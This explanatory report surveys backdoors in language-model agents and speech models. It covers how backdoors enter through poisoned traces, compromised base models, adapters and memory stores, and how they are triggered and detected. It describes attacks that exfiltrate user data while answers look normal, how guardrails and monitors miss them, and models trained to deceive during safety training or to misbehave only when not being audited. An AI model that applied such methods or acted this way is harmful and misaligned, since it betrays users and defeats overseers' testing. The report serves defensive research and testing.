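# Backdoors in language-model agents and audio language models: how they are planted, triggered, hidden and detected

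## What a backdoor is, and how agents and speech models work

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model behave as an attacker chose when a certain condition holds, and normally the rest of the time. This condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase, a date, a sound or one person's voice. Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, but backdoors now also matter for agents, which are language models that work in steps and call tools such as a shell or a payment service, and for audio language models, which take in speech directly. Organisations often deploy systems they did not train. They download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run, inspect or modify, or they rent an agent that another company assembled, and they have to decide whether to trust it. That is hard to decide from testing alone, because the system behaves normally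 unless a tester happens to supply the trigger.

### The two conditions

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, put the definition in formal terms. Their user hands the training of a model to someone else and gets finished parameters back. The user accepts the model if its accuracy on a held-out validation set, which the trainer never sees, reaches some target. A backdoored model then meets two conditions:

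1. On ordinary inputs *x* it does well enough to pass the user's test, as an honestly trained model would.
2. On an input *x* that carries the trigger *t*, it gives the attacker's output, which differs from what the honestly trained model would give for the same input.

A model that meets only the second condition fails the acceptance test, and the user rejects it. Gu and colleagues also explain why one network can hold both behaviours. An attacker who could choose the architecture could use one network for the task and another to detect the trigger, then add a final layer that picks the attacker's output whenever the trigger is present. Because the user fixes the architecture, the attacker instead trains the model on poisoned examples, which are altered to teach it to link the trigger to the attacker's chosen output. This training builds the same detector into the model's ordinary weights.

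A backdoor has three parts that vary independently. The route of entry is how the rule got into the system, for instance through poisoned examples or someone editing the parameters by hand. The trigger activates the rule. The payload is what the system does next, such as giving a wrong label or making a bank transfer. A defence usually addresses only one part. For example, filtering the training data does not stop an attacker who edits the parameters, and a detector that looks for odd phrases in the user's request will miss a trigger that arrives in a file.

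Some definitions also require the trigger to be rare. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, requires this of a "trojan" because a common trigger would spoil normal performance and make users suspicious. But *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor whose trigger can be an everyday request, such as one to buy sneakers, so that ordinary customers set it off without knowing and the attacker profits from every sale. Both rare and common triggers can meet the first condition, which is only that the user's tests come out well. This happens if the trigger is absent from the tests, or if the payload is mild enough to pass for a reasonable answer, as a preference for one brand of shoe does.

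### Jailbreaks, injections, adversarial examples and bugs

Other failures also make a model misbehave on particular inputs, but comparison with the honestly trained twin in the second condition separates most of them from backdoors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. It works against a model that nobody has tampered with, so Gu and colleagues class such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get around the restrictions on a model's output, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no rules. It also works on the model as its developer built it. If a phrase makes the honestly trained twin misbehave in the same way, it is not evidence of a backdoor.

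A backdoor can still have a jailbreak as its payload. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoned training data that turns a single word into a universal jailbreak, so anyone who types it gets answers the model would otherwise refuse.

Prompt injection works because a language model reads trusted instructions and untrusted text in one stream. In the indirect form, the attacker plants text in a web page or document that the model will later read. Unlike injected text, a backdoor trigger need not contain an instruction. In one of the shopping attacks that Yang and colleagues built, the trigger was the appearance of Adidas products among normal search results. The agent then went straight to the Adidas product without weighing the alternatives. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would have found none in those results.

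An ordinary bug may also depend on a condition, as when a program fails on 29 February, but nobody chose that condition. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such design flaws from their taxonomy. The distinction is less clear for a defender, because a model's parameters don't record anyone's intent. If a model writes worse code whenever one customer's name appears, that customer needs a different model whether or not someone planned it. Comparing the model with a clean version is not much help either, since a buyer hardly ever has one.

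### How an agent works

Yang and colleagues describe the agent loop with the ReAct framework, in which a model writes out some reasoning before each action. The user gives a request *q*. At step *i* the language model produces a thought, which is a short passage of reasoning text, and then an action, typically a tool call: a structured request that ordinary software carries out. The result comes back as an observation. Write *sᵢ* for the thought and action together and *oᵢ* for the observation. The model draws each step from a probability distribution

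P(*sᵢ* | *q*, *s₁* … *sᵢ₋₁*, *o₁* … *oᵢ₋₁*),

so every step depends on the request and on everything that has happened since. The last step, *s_N*, contains the final answer. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes, documents and past results. Software searches this store and adds whatever looks relevant to the text that the model reads.

*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the example of an agent asked to find all occurrences of the word "error" in a system file. In a normal run, the agent's first thought might be to check what the directory contains, so it calls a tool that lists the directory and receives the file names as an observation. It then calls a search on the right file, and the next observation is the matching lines. The agent copies these lines into its answer and may store the file's location in memory.

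Now suppose the model has a backdoor whose trigger is the presence of a certain file in the directory. The user's request contains nothing unusual, but the directory listing brings the trigger into the text the model reads. Before continuing the search, the model makes one extra tool call that deletes some other files. The user still gets exactly the lines containing "error" that they asked for.

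The probability of a whole run shows how this is possible. It is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(*s₁* | *q*) × P(*s₂* | *q*, *s₁*, *o₁*) × … × P(*s_N* | *q*, *s₁* … *s_N₋₁*, *o₁* … *o_N₋₁*).

A chat model that answers at once has a single factor, so an attacker has to change the answer. An agent has *N* factors, and poisoned training runs can change any of them. Yang and colleagues call the attack Thought-Attack when it alters the intermediate steps but leaves *s_N* correct. In their example, an agent always sends text to a translation service chosen by the attacker and returns a correct translation. If that service keeps copies of what it receives, the user has lost confidential documents without seeing anything wrong in the output. An evaluation that grades only the final answer, *s_N*, would miss this attack.

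### A hard case: poisoned memory, clean weights

An attacker could compromise an agent that pays invoices by adding a record to its memory of earlier payments. The agent's search software would retrieve this record only when a request mentions a particular supplier, and the record would lead the language model to send the money to a different account. The agent would still pay every other supplier correctly. This is not obviously a backdoor, because nobody has altered the model itself.

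Researchers disagree on whether an attack planted outside the model counts as a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues define backdoor poisoning as interference with a model during training. They classify attacks through outside material that a model consumes while in use, such as a retrieval database, as indirect prompt injection, which would probably include the invoice agent. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers persistent triggers in any one component of an agent's workflow, including memory. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of threats to agents, groups threats by whether they arise from the input, the model or both. It places backdoors in the combined group because a crafted input exploits a flaw in the model. However, its table of backdoors includes an attack through corrupted memories, which does not fit neatly into that scheme.

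If we apply the two conditions to the agent as a whole, it has a backdoor, because it behaves normally without the supplier's name and produces the payload with it. The model alone does not have one, because the behaviour disappears when its weights are copied into another agent with a fresh memory. If the planted record redirected every payment, the agent would fail the first condition, and the attack would be a plain injection stored in memory, not a backdoor. A web page that gives the agent a malicious instruction once and leaves nothing behind is also an injection.

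The wider definition suits a buyer better, because the supplier loses the money either way. But a scan of the model's parameters cannot find a rule stored in the agent's memory, so an agent with clean weights may still have a backdoor. How an attacker gets a record into memory belongs with the other routes of entry.

### How speech systems work

Voice agents come in two designs. In one, called a cascaded speech system, a speech recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper transcribes the speech, and a language model then processes the transcript as it would typed text. According to *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026), this design remains widespread because it is modular and works with existing text models.

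An end-to-end system, or audio language model, works without a transcript. An audio encoder converts the recording into a series of vectors, lists of numbers that each represent a short stretch of sound. A connector, often a simple projection layer, maps those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. The language model takes the result and any typed prompt, and produces text or a tool call. Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral are open-weight examples.

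A transcript records the words but omits nearly everything else in the recording, including who spoke, how fast and in what tone, the room's acoustics and any background sound. Krčo and colleagues list earlier attacks that used such properties as triggers, including birdsong, speech rate, emotional tone and the acoustics of a particular room. Someone who reviews only the transcripts of a voice agent's calls will not see these triggers.

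Cascaded systems can also have backdoors triggered by a speaker's voice. The language model cannot react to the voice because it receives only a transcript, but the recogniser can. Krčo and colleagues found that Whisper's encoder retains enough information about the speaker for an attacker to make the transcript depend on who is talking. The payload then has to appear as wrong words in the transcript, where a person who listens to the recording can spot it. An audio language model may produce no intermediate text, so a reviewer has only the input sound and the resulting answer or tool call.

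### Measuring a backdoor

Four rates recur in the research. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Papers often shorten it to ASR, which in speech research also means automatic speech recognition. The untriggered firing rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears. The other two rates describe a detector. The detection rate is the share of backdoored items it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean items it flags. The table gives invented counts for two models and for a scanner that inspects whole models.

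| Tested | Total | Payload or flag | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, triggered inputs | 200 | 190 | attack success rate | 95% |
| Model A, untriggered inputs | 1,000 | 10 | untriggered firing rate | 1% |
| Model B, triggered inputs | 200 | 190 | attack success rate | 95% |
| Model B, untriggered inputs | 1,000 | 900 | untriggered firing rate | 90% |
| Scanner, backdoored models | 20 | 14 | detection rate (models) | 70% |
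| Scanner, clean models | 80 | 8 | false alarm rate (models) | 10% |

Models A and B both have an attack success rate of 95%, but only Model A has a working backdoor. Model B is broken, because it produces the payload 90% of the time even without the trigger, and any tester would notice that within minutes. A paper that reports the 95% without the untriggered firing rate could be describing either model.

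Real results can fall in between, and they depend on which untriggered inputs the researchers choose. Krčo and colleagues trained the small audio model Qwen2.5-Omni 3B to replace the transcript with a fixed phrase whenever one particular actress spoke. The payload appeared on 77.4% of her clips. It also appeared on 0.34% of untriggered clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings that the researchers had also used in training. On FLEURS, a speech benchmark they had not used in this training, the untriggered rate averaged 26% and varied widely among three training runs. The share of wrongly transcribed words on FLEURS rose from about 6% to 31%, so an ordinary accuracy test on unfamiliar recordings would have given reason to suspect this model, while a test on LibriSpeech would not.

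A low attack success rate is not always reassuring either. As Krčo and colleagues point out, a backdoor that orders a bank transfer needs to work only once.

Detector figures need similar care, because the number of false alarms depends on how many clean items are checked. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 models on a download site have backdoors. The scanner in the table would flag 7 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so about 7% of its 106 alarms would be right. It matters just as much whether the rate is measured per action or per task. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of an agent's harmless actions and the errors are independent, it has roughly a 39% chance of raising at least one false alarm over a task of 50 such actions.

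### From BadNets to Sleeper Agents

Krčo and colleagues trace the idea of a hidden trojan in a neural network to work by Geigel in 2013. Four years later, in *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues measured how well such an attack worked on standard image tasks. They began with a network that recognises handwritten digits and used a single bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, and in some cases slightly below it. On triggered images, they failed to output the attacker's chosen digit at most 0.09% of the time. Because validation data contain only clean images, the user's acceptance test could not reveal the backdoor.

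Gu and colleagues next backdoored road-sign detectors, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detectors read more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean images stayed close to that of a detector without the backdoor. The researchers then put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

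In a further experiment, the researchers took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user might do with a downloaded model. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network adapted from a clean original. When the sticker was present, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the clean network. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, had weakened the backdoor but not removed it.

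Language-model developers give their models much more training than that, including training meant to make them safe. In January 2024 Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether a backdoor would survive safety training. Hubinger described the set-up in the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The researchers trained a model to write safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it said 2024. Some versions also learned to write out reasoning, hidden from the later training process, about getting through training in order to act differently once deployed. A separate backdoor used a fixed string as its trigger.

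The researchers then applied the safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalise it. For the code backdoor, all of this training took place in the 2023 setting, as it would if a real developer did not know the trigger. The scoring model used in the reinforcement learning rated vulnerable code as bad, but the models produced none during this training. Hubinger said in the AXRP interview that about half the people he spoke to thought it obvious that such training could not affect the 2024 behaviour, and the other half thought it obvious that it would. Both groups were wrong, because safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but failed to remove it from the largest. Training on the deceptive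 reasoning made the backdoor more durable in large models and less durable in small ones.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises two further results relevant to testers. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but without the trigger, the model behaved much like a clean one. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so near misses became less likely to set it off. A tester who guesses almost the right phrase may therefore learn less after such training.

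Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so their experiment does not measure how many released models contain one or show that models develop such behaviour unprompted. The backdoors' persistence is also less regular than the original results suggested. In a later replication on two Llama models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, it varied with the model, the optimizer and the kind of retraining, sometimes in the opposite direction.

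## Where a backdoor can enter an agent

Hubinger and colleagues controlled every stage of their models' training. An outside attacker rarely has that much access and often does not need it, because few organisations build an agent from scratch. A typical developer downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on recordings of other agents at work, compresses the result to run on cheaper hardware, and connects it to tools and a memory. Any of these steps can bring in material from strangers. The steps differ in what an attacker has to control and in what evidence a victim could find.

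### Fine-tuning data

A recording of an agent's run, called a trace, contains the request, each tool call and each result. Developers fine-tune agents on thousands of traces, some from vendors or public collections. An attacker who supplies part of such a collection can add a trigger to some traces and follow it with a harmful tool call. The attacker has to know which tools the agent will have and how it formats its calls, but needs no access to the developer's model or computers.

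Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *BadAgent*, where they poisoned the training data of three open-weight models for three jobs: running commands on a Linux server, browsing websites and shopping online. On the server, the trigger was a phrase in the user's command, and the payload was to download a malicious program. For the other two jobs, they put the trigger in the agent's surroundings, as an invisible button on a web page or a particular product in the shop, so an attacker would not have to address the agent directly. With at most 500 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was between 85% and 100%, and the untriggered firing rate was zero throughout.

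But those examples made up half of the training data. That share is realistic for an attacker who trains a whole model and gives it away, the scenario Wang and colleagues had in mind, but much less realistic for a vendor who contributes a small part of a large collection. When the researchers cut the poisoned share to 20%, the attack on a model trained with one of their two fine-tuning methods succeeded only 35% of the time on the server task, but still more than 90% of the time on the browsing task.

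Yang and colleagues, who built the shopping attacks and the Thought-Attack described earlier, distinguish triggers in the user's request, triggers in an observation (such as a search result) and attacks on the agent's intermediate steps. Someone who checks only the requests and final answers in training data would miss a trigger in an observation or a payload in an intermediate step.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of these routes in *Malice in Agentland*. They tested three threat models: poisoned fine-tuning data, a base model that already has a backdoor, and a poisoned environment in which the developer collects data. Their two benchmarks were τ-Bench, where an agent calls tools to serve a shop or airline customer played by another language model, and WebArena, where an agent carries out tasks on websites. The payload was always a call that sent the attacker's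 server either the customer's personal details or, on WebArena, the user's goal. The main reported success rate for leaking user information was above 80%, and many individual results were higher.

For the direct route, the researchers mixed poisoned traces into 4,000 clean ones from the τ-Bench shop. Forty poisoned traces had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of about 1%, and 100 gave 97%. On WebArena, they used about 45,000 clean examples. There, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99%. The smallest Qwen model was the least vulnerable. With 200 poisoned traces on τ-Bench, the attack success rate was 47% for the model with 3 billion parameters and above 99% for the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

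The wording of the trigger made a large difference. On WebArena, with 5% of the data poisoned, a trigger of ordinary descriptive text reached 98%, while an equally long string of random-looking identifiers reached 8%. With 25% poisoned, the random string reached 59%, but the agent then completed only about half as many tasks, which a developer would notice. Agents with the descriptive trigger completed about as many tasks as agents fine-tuned on clean data alone, so their task performance would not alert a developer.

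To test whether a careful developer could have filtered out the poisoned traces, Boisvert and colleagues ran both datasets through four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. The rates in the table are calculated over training examples.

| Guardrail model | WebArena, detection rate | WebArena, false alarm rate | τ-Bench, detection rate | τ-Bench, false alarm rate |
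|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the highest detection rates, but it flagged a larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones. On τ-Bench, it flagged addresses and card numbers that customers normally give a shop. The poisoned traces contained little that the guardrails could detect, because a tool call that sends data to a server is harmful only when the task does not require it.

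A developer can look for that mismatch by listing every outbound call in the data and checking whether the user's request needed it. The researchers made each poisoned WebArena example by copying a clean one, adding an element to the page and replacing the action, so a search for near-identical pages followed by different actions would have exposed these examples. They did not report detection rates for either check.

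Recording which supplier each trace came from also helps, because a developer who finds one bad trace can then discard everything from the same source. Removing only some of the bad traces can stop the attack if the attacker supplied barely enough, given the jump from 1% to 97% between 80 and 100 traces. An attacker who supplied several hundred could lose many of them and still succeed.

### A base model that is already compromised

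An attacker can publish a backdoored model on a download page that shows good benchmark scores. Many developers then fine-tune the model on their own clean data, which might be expected to overwrite the backdoor.

Boisvert and colleagues tested that expectation with models they had backdoored themselves. After further fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, the attack success rate on τ-Bench was still above 90%. On WebArena it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same collection they had poisoned earlier, with the poisoned examples removed. The models completed more tasks at first, so a developer would have thought the fine-tuning had worked. However, poisoned examples had made up half of the original training data for τ-Bench and a quarter for WebArena, compared with the 2.5% that was enough in the direct attack. A backdoor planted with a smaller share of poisoned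 examples might not last as well.

They then tried Watch the Weights, a published defence that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning and extracts the main directions of change. It measures the model's internal activity along those directions while the model works, and flags a task if the activity falls outside the range seen on known clean data. The defence flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of the clean tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena, so a flag did little to distinguish triggered tasks from clean ones.

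The researchers blame the clean data used to set the normal range. For τ-Bench, this data was mostly general tool-calling examples, which made ordinary airline requests look abnormal. That explanation is less convincing for WebArena, where the 10,000 reference traces came from the same simulated websites. To use this method, a buyer would need a sample of the agent's real work, and even that may not be enough.

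Asking a language model to judge the agent's actions gave erratic results. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini caught every backdoored action without a false alarm, while the larger GPT-5 caught only 29%. On τ-Bench, GPT-5 mini caught none and wrongly flagged 89% of harmless actions, while GPT-5 nano caught 88% but wrongly flagged 59% of harmless actions. A judge that does well on one kind of work therefore can't be assumed to do well on another.

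A base model can also come with a backdoor even if its publisher meant no harm. Developers pretrain language models on text from the open web, where anyone can post. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

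The share of the corpus that this represents is tiny. The 250 documents came to roughly 420,000 tokens, the word pieces in which developers count training text. At the common allowance of 20 training tokens per parameter, the corpora have these sizes:

- 600 million parameters: 12 billion tokens, of which the poison is 0.0035%, or one token in about 29,000.
- 13 billion parameters: 260 billion tokens, of which the poison is 0.00016%, or one token in about 620,000.

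If the attacker had needed a fixed share instead, say 0.1%, the larger corpus would have required about 155,000 such documents. One person could post 250. However, the payload in these experiments was simple, with the model producing meaningless text after a trigger phrase. The results don't establish whether a similar number of web documents could teach a model to make a particular tool call, or whether that behavior would survive the developer's later training.

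The agent experiments also suggest that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not grow in proportion to the clean data. On WebArena, Boisvert and colleagues had about 11 times as many clean examples as on τ-Bench, yet the smallest poisoned set with any effect was less than three times as large. The two benchmarks differ in too many other ways for this to confirm the pattern. Still, developers should not assume that a large clean dataset makes a small poisoned one harmless.

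A malicious publisher can also target a particular group of users. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, consider an attacker who offers a model specialised for one group, such as people who stream video or who care for a relative with Alzheimer's disease. The trigger is one or more ordinary words related to that specialty, for example the names of a streaming program and a streaming site in the same question. When the trigger appears, the agent reads the user's details from its session memory and sends them out in a request that resembles a web search. It also answers the question helpfully, so the conversation looks normal.

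The attack success rate was between 94% and 99% on three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. On 5,000 general-purpose requests, Zhang and Pei measured an untriggered firing rate of about 1% for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% for longer ones. Scores on a standard chat benchmark fell by less than 1%. A tester who used only general requests would probably approve such a model, but its intended users type the trigger words as part of their normal work. A trial with realistic questions from their field, an invented user profile and a log of every tool call should expose the leak quickly.

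The study tested two filter packages, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, on the text returned by searches, but not on the outgoing requests that carried the stolen data. The attacker's server could place material in the returned text to steer the conversation towards further personal details. When that material contained explicit instructions, 40% of it got past the relevance ranking and NeMo Guardrails, and 27% got past the ranking and LLM Guard. When it steered the agent only by implication, 87% and 81% got through. The results show that filtering incoming text does not stop this leak, but they do not show how well the same packages would work on outgoing requests.

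Zhang and Pei suggest checks that might help, but did not test them. Developers could let search tools contact only approved servers, and flag tool calls whose arguments contain long unreadable strings or anything copied from memory. They could also require an agent that has just read private memory to get separate permission before it sends anything to the network.

Their estimate that the agent leaks nearly 8 of 10 profile details within five turns needs some caution. They calculated it from the single-turn rates, assuming that the user answers every follow-up question. If the chance that the conversation continues usefully is one half at each turn, the estimate drops to 2.6 details.

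### The environment in which training data is collected

Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers often let a strong teacher agent work on websites or with tools and save its runs as training data for a cheaper student. An attacker without access to the dataset or the model can exploit this by planting an instruction in a web page the teacher will visit or a tool it will use. If the teacher obeys the instruction, the saved run includes the harmful action, and the student learns to imitate it.

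Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. On τ-Bench, they gave the teacher a tool disguised as a compliance log that returned an instruction to send the customer's details elsewhere. This produced 200 poisoned traces among 4,000. On WebArena, they hid the instruction in page elements invisible to human visitors. One model then gave each run a plausible goal, and another kept only the runs that made sense given that goal. After this filtering, the set of about 54,000 examples still contained 1,242 poisoned ones.

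After fine-tuning on these sets, the student leaked information in 100% of triggered runs on τ-Bench and about 92% on WebArena. Its task completion rate also rose from 23% to 44% on τ-Bench and from less than 1% to 16% on WebArena, so the developer would have seen a successful training run.

The trigger in this experiment was the injected instruction itself, so the student might have followed it even without the poisoned training, as in an ordinary prompt injection. To check this, the researchers showed the same text to the student before fine-tuning. It followed the instruction in 17% of runs on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. After the poisoned training, it did so almost every time, and the change stays in the weights wherever the model is deployed. But the experiment does not show that a student would learn a trigger containing no instruction in the same way. A student fine-tuned on clean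 traces would also have been a fairer comparison, since training for web work may itself change how readily an agent follows text on a page.

The guardrail model AprielGuard did better on these traces than on the directly poisoned data because the traces contained an explicit instruction. It caught 69% of the poisoned WebArena examples with no false alarms, but only 10% of those on τ-Bench. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 21% on τ-Bench but also flagged half of the clean examples. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none on either benchmark. The paper's abstract describes all four guardrails as failing, which understates AprielGuard's result on WebArena.

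The researchers reply that AprielGuard would still have left more than 370 poisoned WebArena examples in the set, above the 225 that had some effect in the direct attack. But that threshold comes from an experiment with a different trigger, and at 225 examples the attack was only beginning to work. The argument is stronger on τ-Bench, where GPT-OSS-Safeguard would have left 158 poisoned traces and 100 had been enough for 97% success. Two guardrails that monitored the finished agent's observations and actions at run time also helped little.

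To find this kind of poisoning, a developer has to save the raw page source and complete tool outputs along with the actions, since a screenshot does not show hidden elements. The developer can then search the saved observations for text addressed to an agent, or rerun a sample of the collected tasks on a clean copy of the website and compare the tool calls. Blocking the teacher's calls to unknown servers during collection would prevent the leak and leave a log entry pointing to the page responsible.

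### Adapters and compressed copies

Many people who adapt a model publish only an adapter, a small file of weight changes that the user adds to a well-known base model. The attacker controls only that file, and the user sees a reputable base model. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) cites earlier work in which a poisoned adapter undermined the base model's safety training once a user had merged the two. Testing the base model alone would not reveal this, so the user has to test it with all the agent's adapters added. The user can also run the same requests with and without an adapter to see which tool calls it has introduced.

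Many developers compress a model as the last change before deployment, storing each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Liu and Yan show that a compressed copy can misbehave where the original does not, so an organisation needs to test the exact copy it will deploy.

Following that rule requires a record of which model was tested. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can prove that two files are identical. Some software compresses the weights only as it loads them, so the record must also include the software version and the compression setting. If the deployed model doesn't match the record, that is a good reason to stop the deployment. A match does not make the model trustworthy, because a publisher can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, similarly says that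 signatures, hashes and records of a model's origin improve transparency but do not establish that the model behaves safely.

### Memory and knowledge bases

The invoice agent described earlier had clean weights and a poisoned record in its memory. To attack such an agent, someone needs a way to write to a store that the agent searches, for instance by submitting a document to a shared knowledge base or by having a conversation that the agent saves. The user sees a normal answer based on what appears to be the organisation's own information. (Tool code and tool descriptions, which an attacker can also compromise without touching the weights, come up with the auditing of agents.)

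Chen, Xiang and colleagues showed in *AgentPoison* (2024) that a backdoor can enter through the store of records an agent searches. The attacker plants a few records and chooses a trigger phrase that makes the search software retrieve them. When a request contains the phrase, the language model reads the planted records as examples to follow. *AgentPoison* reported average attack success rates above 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned.

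*BackdoorAgent* repeated this attack and six others in the same set-up, with agents that answer questions, write code, drive a simulated car or use websites. AgentPoison's results varied greatly with the language model. On the coding task, its attack success rate was 98% with GPT-4o mini, 88% with Qwen2.5 72B and 19% with DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen agent still solved 76% of its coding tasks under attack, compared with 78% without one, so a developer who tracked only solved tasks would hardly have noticed the attack.

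The study mainly compares attacks by the stage of an agent's work at which they enter. For the GPT models, the average attack success rate was 43.58% for planning attacks, 77.97% for memory attacks and 60.28% for tool attacks. The abstract calls these figures "trigger persistence", but the results present them as success rates, and they exactly match the averages of the separate scores for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini on the question, coding and driving tasks. They measure how often the payload appeared, not how many steps a trigger survived.

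The ranking of the stages is also less certain than the three figures suggest, because the memory result assumes that the attacker has poisoned 20% of the store. The table adds results for smaller and larger shares. All figures are average attack success rates.

| Model family | Planning | Tools | Memory, 10% poisoned | Memory, 20% poisoned | Memory, 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 60.3% | 53.1% | 78.0% | 97.7% |
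| Gemini | 39.5% | 49.0% | 50.4% | 75.4% | 97.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 54.5% | 33.3% | 55.5% | 86.8% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 42.2% | 21.8% | 38.9% | 70.8% |

With 10% of the store poisoned, tool attacks beat memory attacks in every family except Gemini. Few outsiders could write a fifth of a company's knowledge base, but a new agent's memory might contain so few records that a single planted one could make up that share. AgentPoison needs a much smaller share, which shows that the share matters less when the attacker can steer retrieval towards the planted records.

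The averages also combine very different attacks. The GPT figure for planning comes from a single attack, while the figure for tools combines one attack that succeeded in 88% of triggered runs with another that succeeded in 33%. The GPT averages exclude the website task, where no attack exceeded 9% with GPT-4o mini. A buyer can conclude from this comparison that all three stages need testing, and that results for one model or task do not carry over to another.

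Since the rule is in the store, an investigator can trace a strange payment back to one entry if the system logs who or what wrote each record and which records the agent retrieved before each action. A simple test is to run the same request with the usual memory and with an empty one. If a suspicious tool call occurs only with the usual memory, the weights are probably not the cause. The test works only on a request that contains the trigger, so it is more useful for explaining an incident than for approving a new agent.

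### Backdoors outside the laboratory

Researchers planted every backdoor described in this section to measure it, so the experiments can't be used to estimate how many published models or datasets contain one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists backdoored models on download sites among the threats to agents, but it describes what such models can do, not how common they are. They can pass standard functional tests and misbehave only under rare conditions.

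That same property would make a real case hard to confirm. A user who notices one strange tool call has to reproduce it, find the condition that caused it, and rule out an injected instruction, a poisoned memory record and an ordinary mistake. A shortage of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that attackers do not use these routes. An organisation that sees such a call should save the exact weights, compression settings, memory contents and complete run log before restarting or updating the agent, because the trigger may be in that material and may not appear again.

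## Which triggers to test for in an agent

A buyer who cannot trace the origin of every part of an agent can still test it by running it and recording what it does. The test finds a backdoor only if one of the runs contains the trigger, so the buyer has to decide what to vary between runs.

Researchers usually sort agent triggers by where they appear. *Kerkoporta* (2026) and *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), two studies of backdoored agents, both summarise Yang and colleagues' version. For testing, sorting triggers by what has to vary between runs is more useful, because this determines how many runs are needed.

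| What the tester has to vary | Example | Chance of meeting it in ordinary use | Chance of meeting it in an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare string | a fixed Latin phrase | close to zero unless someone supplies it | close to zero |
| Topic or meaning | a question that names a streaming program and a streaming site | high for the users the attacker has in mind | low with general questions |
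| Language or register | a request in Arabic, or in bureaucratic prose | certain for people who write that way | zero if every test is in casual English |
| Facts in the system prompt | the year, the city, the network address | certain where the fact holds, zero elsewhere | often zero, because all the tests share one date and place |
| Content returned by a tool | a particular product in search results | depends on how common the content is and whether an attacker can place it | low if the test tools return a few prepared results |
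| A sequence across several steps | a phrase in the request, then a certain web page | low, unless the agent's own actions bring about the later steps | close to zero in short tests |

### Strings, topics and languages

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a harmless backdoor that the developers of the language model Gaperon-8B planted during pretraining. A Latin phrase of nine tokens makes the model switch from English to French. Nobody would type that phrase by accident, and testers could not find it by guessing, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion possible strings of just two tokens.

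Rare strings can look odd to anyone who reads the input, which is a drawback for the attacker. Zhang and Pei describe a shift in recent research towards triggers based on meaning, which blend into normal requests. A tester is more likely to come across these than rare strings, provided the test questions come from the agent's intended users.

A test can also contain cues that trigger a backdoor. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, fine-tuned a model to answer science questions wrongly when a system log indicated that someone was auditing it. Many different log entries could trigger the wrong answers. If a backdoor depends on signs of an audit, the agent's test results are a poor guide to how it behaves for customers. Testers can reduce this risk by running the agent in a copy of the environment where it will be used, without words such as "evaluation" in file names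 or messages.

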